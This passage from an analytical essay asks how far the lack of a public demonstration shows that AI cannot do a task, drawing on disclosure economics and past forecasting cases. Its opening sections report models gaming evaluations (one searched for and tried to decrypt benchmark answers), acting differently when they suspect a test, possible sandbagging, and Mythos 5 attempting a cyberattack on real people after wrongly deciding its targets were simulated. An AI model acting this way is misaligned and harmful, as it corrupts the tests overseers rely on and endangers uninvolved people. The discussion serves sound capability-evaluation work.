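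Suspecting a test can also make a model try harder, or at least score higher. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, looked for the benchmark's answers online and tried to decrypt them. Mythos 5 did not hold back during a security incident in AISI's own testing in July 2026, when it attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in later simulations, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and frequently went ahead with the attack.

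A model's suspicion that it is being tested is one of the conditions for sandbagging, but it isn't evidence that the model has sandbagged. A thought that occurs in 96% of runs, good and bad, can't explain why a particular run failed. Testers could get better evidence by giving a model the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work. If it did consistently better on the disguised version, they would have reason to think it was holding back on the other.

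Test awareness is a bigger problem for judging a model's conduct than for judging its skill. A model can behave well for the length of a test, but knowing about the test isn't enough to solve a hard problem, so a correct proof shows skill even if the model knew it was being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's values without substantial further experiments.

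Refusals can also make a model look less able than it is, though they are easier to see. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs in one of AISI's security tests, and that AISI left those runs out when it calculated the success rate. Counting them as failures would have cut the success rate to about a third of that figure.

### How much the worry should count

Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for a missing demonstration when laboratories sell the skill, as they do with programming. Developers train models on huge numbers of programming tasks that software can grade, and in the experiments this kind of training removed hidden underperformance. Customers also use the skill every day, and a model that failed only when it recognised a test would still show them its ability. Sandbagging is therefore a better explanation for a failed test than for years without any public success,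 which would require the model to hold back from nearly everyone who tried to use the skill.

Holding back is harder to rule out when the skill is dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers train models not to help with such work, which could leave a tendency to answer badly as well as to refuse. The model may also be able to tell from the subject that a question is probably a test. Few people use the skill openly, so there is little ordinary use to compare with the test results, and correct examples are scarce and hazardous to handle. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous skill is also much more harmful than with a harmless one. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires elicitation methods that minimise the chance of a model underperforming strategically.

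The estimate of *s*, the probability that a test would have produced a success if the task were feasible, can include the chance that the model is holding back. In the checklist, a careful but failed test of a leading model lowered the probability of feasibility from 50% to 24%. If there is a 1% chance that a model able to do the task would hide it, the result is still 24%. If the chance is 30%, which may be reasonable for some dangerous skills, the failure lowers the probability only to 34%. These inputs are guesses, but even with the higher one, the failure is still real evidence against feasibility.

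Testers can address the higher figure if they have permission to retrain the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on the tested task itself before trusting a low score. Outside testers often can't do this with a company's closed model, so a reader of a reassuring safety report should check whether the developer did it. Because of the Oak result, the reader should also check whether the training used correct answers to the dangerous task or only to a safer substitute.

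## Would a success have been made public?

Even if someone tests a model fairly on a task and it succeeds, outsiders see no demonstration unless somebody publishes the result. In the earlier example of a profitable task, a success had a 0.9 chance of becoming public, and the absence of a demonstration lowered the probability that the task was feasible from 50% to 19%. If that chance were 0.2, the probability would fall only to 45%.

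Economists have studied when firms reveal what they know. Their theory starts from an argument that firms will reveal almost everything.

### Why good news tends to come out

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out what economists call unravelling. Suppose each firm knows the quality of its product but buyers don't, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A firm can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

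If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, the average quality. Every firm above 0.5 would then gain by proving its quality. Once those firms do, the silent ones average 0.25, and buyers pay only that much for an unproven product. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving their quality, which lowers the average again. This continues until only the worst firms are silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent firm is one of the worst.

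If AI laboratories were like this, any laboratory whose model could do something valuable would demonstrate it, so a laboratory that gave no demonstration would almost certainly have no such model.

### When it pays to keep quiet

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something, as Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If the cost is 0.2 and every firm below some quality *t* stays silent, the silent firms average *t*/2. A firm exactly at *t* gets *t* − 0.2 by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent, which are equal when *t* is 0.4. So 40% of firms stay silent, and their average quality is 0.2 instead of 0. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no firm discloses and silence is not evidence of low quality.

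Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered buyers who aren't sure whether a firm knows its own quality. A firm with bad news can then hide among firms with no news, because a firm can't easily prove that it doesn't know something. If quality is spread evenly from zero to one and a quarter of firms don't know theirs, informed firms with quality below one-third stay silent. Half of the silent firms are then ones that don't know their quality. Similarly, a laboratory may have published nothing about a task because it has never tried its model on that task.

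The cost of disclosure can also depend on what is disclosed. Verrecchia was considering information that competitors could use, and the best results are often the most worth copying. Suppose disclosure is free for most firms, but any firm above 0.9 would lose 0.7 because rivals would imitate it. The top tenth then stay silent, along with every firm below about 0.35. More than a fifth of the silent firms are in that top tenth, and a buyer who assumes the worst about every silent firm greatly undervalues them.

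### How people judge silence

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the basic argument in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess. Both knew these rules. By the unravelling argument, every first player with a 2 or more should show it, and the second player should read silence as a 1.

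The first players showed high numbers but often hid low ones. Hiding them was to their advantage because the second players guessed too high, which the first players had predicted fairly accurately. The second players became more sceptical after repeated feedback. Suppose the first players hide every 1 and half of the 2s. The hidden numbers then average about 1.3, but a second player who treats silence as no evidence would guess 3.

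People who follow AI get little of this feedback, because a developer that leaves out a poor score seldom publishes it later. They may well assume that missing scores are better than they are. They can also judge missing scores too harshly, because disclosure is often expensive for a laboratory, though it was free in the experiment.

### Scores that developers choose to show

Publishing a benchmark score is easy, and a good one attracts customers, so developers advertise their good results. Some also test privately before choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site let a few developers test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the result they preferred. Between January and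 March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main site, Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the reported score even if no version is better than the others. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the difference was due to chance, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from it. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their true level on average.

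The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the advantage. The simulated advantage is about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions.

A developer that tests this much usually knows its own results, so Dye's reason for silence mostly doesn't apply. A missing score on a popular benchmark is therefore probably disappointing, but it may only be disappointing compared with a rival's. A developer may leave out a score even when its model completes 85% of the benchmark's tasks, because three competitors did better.

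### Successes that stay inside

A company has more reason to withhold a result that could help criminals or competitors than a benchmark score. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think these can be released safely. Some people at both companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) mentioned that the leading laboratories had systems they considered too sensitive to release. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

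The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. Employees who want development to slow down have a reason to stress the danger, and companies that need investors have little reason to correct the impression that they are holding back stronger models. Still, in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

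A laboratory can also have a commercial reason to keep a model to itself. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September post that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He added that the jump in productivity had brought some of the company's plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). The better the model, the more a laboratory loses by sharing it, as in the example where the top tenth of firms stay silent.

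Governments may also give developers legal reasons to keep a success secret. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a dispute over whether national security justifies restricting access to America's most advanced models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned against such restrictions. But the law can also force disclosure, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about important risks.

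A laboratory can keep a model secret and still publish what it achieves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. Mills also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems. Publishing a proof harms nobody, reveals little to competitors about how to build the model and brings enormous prestige. If a secret model had settled another famous conjecture, its laboratory would probably announce the result as soon as it had checked the proof. The lack of an announcement is therefore good evidence that the model hasn't done this, but a laboratory's silence about whether the same model can help design a pathogen is almost no evidence that it can't.

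Accidents can also reveal a hidden ability. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its internal data. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, trying to find out how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI was speeding up the research a great deal, but leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

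METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the public evidence as mainly a trend in benchmark scores, which rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers can't check the redacted material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Someone who had only the public part could reasonably doubt that the pace of progress had doubled.

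Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it could tell readers whether a finding depended on something redacted. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the current acceleration is especially hard to check because, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

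The redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic has something valuable, since a company has less reason to protect methods that don't work. It still has some reason, because a list of failed ideas would save competitors money.

Anthropic had also described its progress modestly in public. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

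The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A developer close to such a threshold has a reason to understate its progress, although it would have a reason to exaggerate it on a leaderboard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, because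 of what it expected from future models.

METR (2026) found that an earlier version of the risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. A developer's reassuring statement is therefore weak evidence that its models lack an ability, unless an outsider has checked the data behind it.

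### How far ahead are the private models?

Internal models can change the apparent pattern of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the internal models rules out that reading, but it raises the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate.

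Nobody outside the laboratories can measure their lead directly. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, suggests that laboratory staff use models that the public may not see for a year or two. That seems too long for a model that its developer intends to sell, since competitors release new ones every few months. If a laboratory instead uses a finished model for three months before releasing it, its staff are three months ahead of the public. At double the pace of 2024 and 2025, that lead equals six months of progress at the earlier rate. A lead of two to six months is a reasonable guess for late 2026, at least on tasks that laboratories train for. If a company stops releasing its best models, its lead grows by a month every month, so Parekh's figure could still prove right.

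The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to limit the lead by law. Amodei had proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. This would give outsiders three months to find out what a model can do before it contributed to a successor. A laboratory could still keep a model secret if it did not use it to build the next one.

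Laboratory staff also use more computing. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a subscriber could get from a $200-a-month plan in that time. At the highest public prices, those tokens would cost about $1,250. Many companies could afford that, so what they lack is access to the secret model, not computing.

People who rely on academic papers are further behind than people who use the public models. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap on publication day that equals about 17 months of progress at the pace Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. So trying a current public model is a better first step than speculating about secret ones.

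The possibility of unreleased models affects how much the lack of a demonstration should lower the probability that a capability exists. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that public models can do a task at 40%, and the chance that only unreleased models can do it at 10%. If public models can do it, there is a 90% chance that somebody would have shown it by now. If only unreleased models can, the chance is 20%. Without a demonstration, the probability that some existing system can do the task falls from 50% to 19%, and unreleased models account for two-thirds of what remains. If the same person had assumed that any capable model would be public, the probability would have fallen to 9%.

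### Criminals, states and disappointed academics

A criminal who automates fraud won't publish the method, but a large wave of AI crime would still become visible because victims would complain. Investigators might not recognise AI's part in it, since a convincing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Criminals who sell tools to each other have to advertise, so police and security companies may see what they offer. The advertisements are poor evidence of what the tools can do, because the sellers may lie.

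States can keep a success secret for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. Three academics in the United States found it independently and published it in 1977, and GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997. Anyone who argued in 1975 that the lack of a public demonstration proved such encryption impossible would have been wrong. But the method stayed unknown to the public for only four years, because the state couldn't stop others from discovering it. States also reveal some abilities on purpose, to deter enemies.

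Academics usually want to publish their successes, and mostly don't report their failures. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed a set of survey experiments from the start, including those that never reached a journal. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, largely because researchers hadn't written up the null results. AI research is a little different, since a surprising failure by a famous model can make a good paper, but a failure that everyone expected leaves researchers with little to write about.

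When teams don't publish their failures, the absence of a demonstration can be stronger evidence that a task isn't feasible than it looks. Suppose ten teams have tried a task, and each would have had an independent 30% chance of success if it were feasible. The chance of all ten failing at a feasible task would be less than 3%, so their failures are strong evidence that it isn't feasible. An outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether all ten teams failed or none of them tried. Asking specialists privately whether they have attempted the task can therefore be more informative than searching the literature again.

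The last column of this table gives rough guesses for the chance that a success becomes public within a year. They can serve as starting values when the reader has no better information about a particular case.

| Who | What they would publish | What they would keep quiet | Chance that a success becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory, with a skill it sells | Its best scores and most impressive examples | Poor scores and failed attempts | 0.9 |
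| AI laboratory, with a dangerous skill or a new training method | General warnings, or a summary by an outside evaluator | The details, and sometimes the model | 0.2–0.5 |
| Start-up | Anything that attracts customers or investors | How the product works and how often it fails | 0.8 |
| Firm that uses AI in its own business | Savings that please shareholders | Methods that competitors could copy | 0.4 |
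| Academics | Successes and surprising failures | Failures that everyone expected | 0.9 |
| Hobbyists | Anything that is fun to show | Abandoned projects | 0.7 |
| Criminals | Advertisements for tools they sell | Methods and profits | 0.3, mostly through victims and police |
| States | Abilities meant to deter enemies | Intelligence methods and secret weapons | 0.1 |

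## How silence turned out in past cases

To check how well silence predicts AI capabilities, we need a list of tasks written before anyone knew which ones AI would do. One such list comes from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who forecast when each of its 32 milestones would become feasible.

Levermore (2023) scored the list in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, and judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones. The median forecasts implied about nine. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

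The researchers had forecast feasibility, but Levermore could count only public demonstrations. If a feasible task had a 70% chance of being demonstrated, ten demonstrations would suggest about 14 feasible tasks, including four of the 22 undemonstrated ones. If the chance was 50%, ten of the 22 would be feasible. The Atari milestone may be one of these. Grace judged it probably feasible in 2020, but Levermore marked it unmet three years later because nobody had played all the games.

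One of Levermore's rulings relied on an argument from silence. ChatGPT had been out for about three months, and Levermore reasoned that if it could earn high marks for a high-school essay, someone would have handed one in and talked about it. The inference may have been right about ChatGPT, but it was out of date almost as soon as Levermore published it. Readers pointed to essays by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that they were good enough, though Bing came too late for the February scoring.

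The median forecast gave eight of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being done by the scoring date. By then, AI had done four of them: winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions. It had not done the other four, which were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. It had also done six of the 24 tasks with worse odds, including writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech.

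That pattern fits the idea that laboratories work on what they can sell. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of StarCraft players in 2019, and further progress would have earned the company little. But language models also happened to suit the tasks that involved text. And incentives can't explain the case of laundry folding, since a robot that did it well would find plenty of buyers.

### Angry Birds

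In Angry Birds, a 2009 mobile game, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. In a 2016 survey of experts, the median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would be able to beat the best human players within two years, 50% within four and 90% within six. Alexander graded the survey separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that this was the only milestone to fall outside the experts' 90% range.

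People had been trying since 2012 to build programs that play Angry Birds as well as the best people. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* describes a yearly competition in which programs play unfamiliar levels. The programs see only screenshots, not the game's internal physics. A small error in the angle of a shot can bring down a different wall, so planning several shots ahead is hard.

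The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine* reports that the 16 contestants in 2012 had five weeks to build a program to play Angry Birds, and that the humans won. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 70 forecasters gave AI a 60% chance of winning in 2017 (*Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?*, 2016), but the humans won again. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) lists deep reinforcement learning among that year's new techniques, but the programs still lost. According to *Hi-Phy* (2021), no program had outperformed people in any of the matches held after each year's contest.

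*Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the competition's organisers as saying that no agent based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals and that even the best agents were far worse than good human players. Most programs only looked for a good shot with the current bird, so the organisers had added deceptive levels, where the obvious first shot leads to a bad result.

Ten years of failure is weaker evidence than it looks, given who was trying. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* credits second place in 2018 to a team of enthusiastic students. No leading laboratory seems to have put a team on the problem for a year, and when a reader asked about the failure, Levermore attributed it mostly to that lack of effort.

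But Levermore was not certain that effort would have worked, and gave a 40–50% chance that the top laboratories could have managed two of four neglected tasks if they had tried for a year: playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, doing laundry, and mastering Go from no more games than a human champion plays. If the four were independent and equally likely, each would have had a little over a one-in-three chance.

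The starting probability therefore matters more here than the silence. Suppose the contest had a 30% chance of producing a winner if the task was feasible. If no one won, the experts' 90% probability of feasibility would fall only to 86%, and a starting probability of one in three would fall to 26%. To bring the experts' figure below 50%, the contest would have needed about a 90% chance of producing a winner if the task was feasible, which is far too much to expect of student teams.

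The most informative recent test is in *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025), where 17 general-purpose models played 34 levels of Angry Birds by looking at a screenshot and choosing an angle and a power. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 14 levels, compared with six for random shots and 22 for the human players, two of the paper's authors with no special skill at the game. Nobody had trained the models for Angry Birds, so the result is good evidence of how well they would have played for a customer in 2025, but weak evidence of what a laboratory could build. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a win over the best human players.

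### Where the rest of the list stands

The high-school essay brought the count to 11 by January 2024. Nobody seems to have published a complete rescoring for 2026, but at least two more tasks should now be counted, and they were among those the experts thought most distant. In 2016, the median respondent expected it to take 50 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, but AI did it in ten. The median forecast for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 35 years. According to *hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, so top scores on the Putnam are almost certainly feasible too.

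Another milestone was playing a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared models with college students on unfamiliar games whose rules the players had to discover, with 21 to 30 students per game. The best student beat every model overall, although Claude Opus 5.5 did better in two of the games. This doesn't show whether models have reached the milestone, because the best of about 25 students is a much higher standard than a novice.

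When the survey's organisers repeated it in 2022, the new respondents expected Angry Birds to be the first task AI mastered, in 2024. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander considered whether the poker question was a trick question, since people don't expect a survey to ask about the past. But the respondents were just as wrong about five tasks they had expected to take AI four to ten years, which ChatGPT performed three months after the survey.

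The respondents had all published at leading machine-learning conferences, yet many had apparently missed news from their own field. Even an expert who knows of no demonstration should therefore allow for a fair chance that one exists.

The first survey's balance between early and late forecasts hasn't lasted either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

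### A trick that cost nothing

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, a way to make language models reason better without changing the models. They put a few worked examples before each question, with every step written out, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This helps because each step becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the model doesn't have to produce the final answer in a single step.

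On a set of school maths problems, the method raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, and that of Google's larger PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on an easier set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. For about a year and a half, someone could have argued that if GPT-3 could do such problems, one of the thousands of people with access would have shown it, since an attempt cost only pennies. The argument was strong by the reasoning in the earlier sections, but it failed because hardly anyone had thought of the method.

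In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that characters did better at arithmetic when they had to explain their working. The players shared this within weeks on gaming forums, where few researchers would have seen it. Researchers did not measure the effect properly until 2022.

Some of the ability may have come from later training, since both papers used newer versions of GPT-3 than the one from 2020, and the method did little for small models. Still, an ability can go unnoticed by thousands of users because nobody has thought of the right method, even when trying it takes little effort.

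### A game that few people needed to win

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. Stratego is much harder for computers than chess because players have to bluff and reason about hidden pieces. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84% of its ranked games on a Stratego website and reached third place there. DeepMind published no stronger version afterwards.

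In November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a game-playing program that was far better than the best human players. They said training it cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts on similar games had cost millions.

For three years, the absence of a superhuman Stratego program was poor evidence that nobody could build one, because there was very little incentive to try and few groups worked on the game. Any of the large laboratories could have found the few thousand dollars needed, but Sokota and colleagues also had to develop better methods of training and search. A laboratory that had set aside a year for the problem in 2022 might have found those methods, or might have got stuck where DeepNash did.

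### Proteins and the drug industry

Weak incentives made silence uninformative in Stratego, but they can't explain why protein folding took so long. Biologists had wanted for half a century to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Since 1994 they had held CASP, a contest every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

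DeepMind first entered CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, in 2018 and won. Its system, AlphaFold, made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next team had the best for three. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard Medical School who worked on the same problem, estimated that DeepMind had made about two contests' worth of progress in one.

AlQuraishi criticized the drug companies even more harshly than the academics. Novartis, Merck, Pfizer and others employed hundreds of thousands of people and had far more use for protein structures than DeepMind's parent company did, yet DeepMind, an outsider with almost no experience of molecular biology, had beaten them. He thought their basic research groups existed mostly for show, because the companies cared only about projects tied to a particular drug.

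The chemist Derek Lowe, who has spent his career in the drug industry, has offered a kinder explanation. Finding a protein's structure seldom holds up a new drug. Far more projects fail because the company picked the wrong protein to target or because the drug turned out to be toxic. If Lowe is right, drug companies had less to gain from solving the problem than an outsider would assume, and anyone who judged an attempt likely because the industry is so large would have overestimated the chance.

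Both explanations suggest counting the groups equipped to get a result, because a large industry with a stake in it may contain nobody whose job is to get it. In 2017, very few groups had skill in deep learning, plenty of computing power and a few free years.

The silence was also misleading for only a short time. Academic groups had shown in 2016 and 2017 that deep networks could predict which parts of a protein touch, one of the main ingredients of AlphaFold. DeepMind needed about two years to develop the system. If a task counts as feasible once a rich laboratory could do it within a year, this one had probably been feasible for about a year when AlphaFold appeared. AlQuraishi estimated that academic groups would have achieved the same result around 2020 anyway.

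### Chess on a 1994 computer

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It was a supercomputer with hundreds of special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In the 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*, a writer who goes by hippke asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed.

The estimate comes from measuring how much weaker Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, plays when it examines fewer positions, and then matching those results to the speeds of old machines. By this estimate, Stockfish would have played at Deep Blue's level on a 486, an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Better software had roughly the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computing power. Chess programs based on neural networks lost much more strength on slow machines.

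The 486 therefore had an unused ability all along. But nobody in 1994 could have made it play that well within a year, because Stockfish uses decades of ideas that programmers had not yet had, and its developers tune it by having versions play millions of games against each other on modern computers. Under the definition of feasible, it was correct in 1994 to conclude from the absence of a demonstration that no desktop computer could beat Kasparov, even though the hardware was good enough.

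The same will probably be true of today's chips. Some later program may get results from them that would astonish the people who now run them, but we can infer little from this about what any laboratory could do within the next year.

### Driverless cars

Few technologies have offered a bigger reward than driverless cars. Google began working on them in 2009. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, and Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robot taxis on the road the following year. By 2022 the industry had spent about $100 billion, according to Bloomberg.

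Throughout the 2010s, no company was visibly running a taxi service without drivers. This was strong evidence that none could, because dozens of well-funded companies were trying, they had hired the best people available, and anyone could have photographed a success on public streets. If a company with this ability had a 95% chance of showing it, silence would have lowered a 50% probability that one existed to 5%, which would have been about right.

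Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over, so completing a single drive was not the obstacle. Nobody could show that a car was reliable enough to go without that person, which takes a great deal of driving to establish. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. That figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

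In October 2020 Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The project had run for 11 years without offering one. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that Waymo's driverless service still isn't what the companies promised, because Waymo has crews who step in while the cars are driving. Passengers can call one crew to report a failure, and another crew can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Whether the missing demonstration has now been made depends on how the claim was worded. The claim that no car can carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel has been false since 2020, but it might still be true that no car can do this without people standing by.

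Some sceptics kept making the argument after it no longer applied. In October 2022, Bloomberg ran its article about the $100 billion under a headline that driverless cars were going nowhere. Members of the public in Phoenix had started riding in them two years earlier.

### Mathematics

In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, which had more or less memorised all of human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a person who knew that much would be noticing things all the time.

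Patel's question was a good one, because a discovery would have been easy to publish and would have brought its finder great prestige. A partial answer came within four months. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write thousands of small programs and other software to score them. One of the programs built a larger cap set, a certain pattern of points, than any mathematician had found. But FunSearch needed a problem whose answers a computer could score automatically, and it was far from being able to prove a deep theorem.

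Over the following two years, AI systems scored higher in contests but made few discoveries. At the July 2025 Olympiad, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, but all of them failed the last and hardest problem.

By the spring of 2026, demonstrations were starting to appear. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) mentions that an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old Paul Erdős problem in May. The article mainly covers the second round of First Proof, held in June. Ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not yet published, so no model could have had access to the solution. Four AI systems worked without human help, and 30 mathematicians judged their answers.

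The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems. In that system, ChatGPT proposed answers, and a panel of chatbots from three companies criticised and improved them. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, also built on ChatGPT, came second, ChatGPT alone came third, and a Princeton system came last. Three of the problems went unsolved.

The headline was that humans had outperformed AI. This result was almost guaranteed, because every problem came from a researcher who had already solved it. A single mathematician probably would not have solved all ten, or perhaps even six, across so many fields. The organisers also allowed only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. One Cambridge mathematician told Castelvecchi he would have liked the companies' internal models to take part, to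 learn what the most advanced AI could do.

Readers in June could correctly conclude that public models were not yet a match for the best specialists, but not that AI was years from a major theorem. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

### Could older models have done it?

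If the models of 2024 or 2025 could have found these proofs with a bigger budget, the silence that puzzled Patel was mostly due to a lack of spending. First Proof offers some evidence for this. All the leading systems used public chatbots, and the two that added extra checking to ChatGPT did better than ChatGPT alone.

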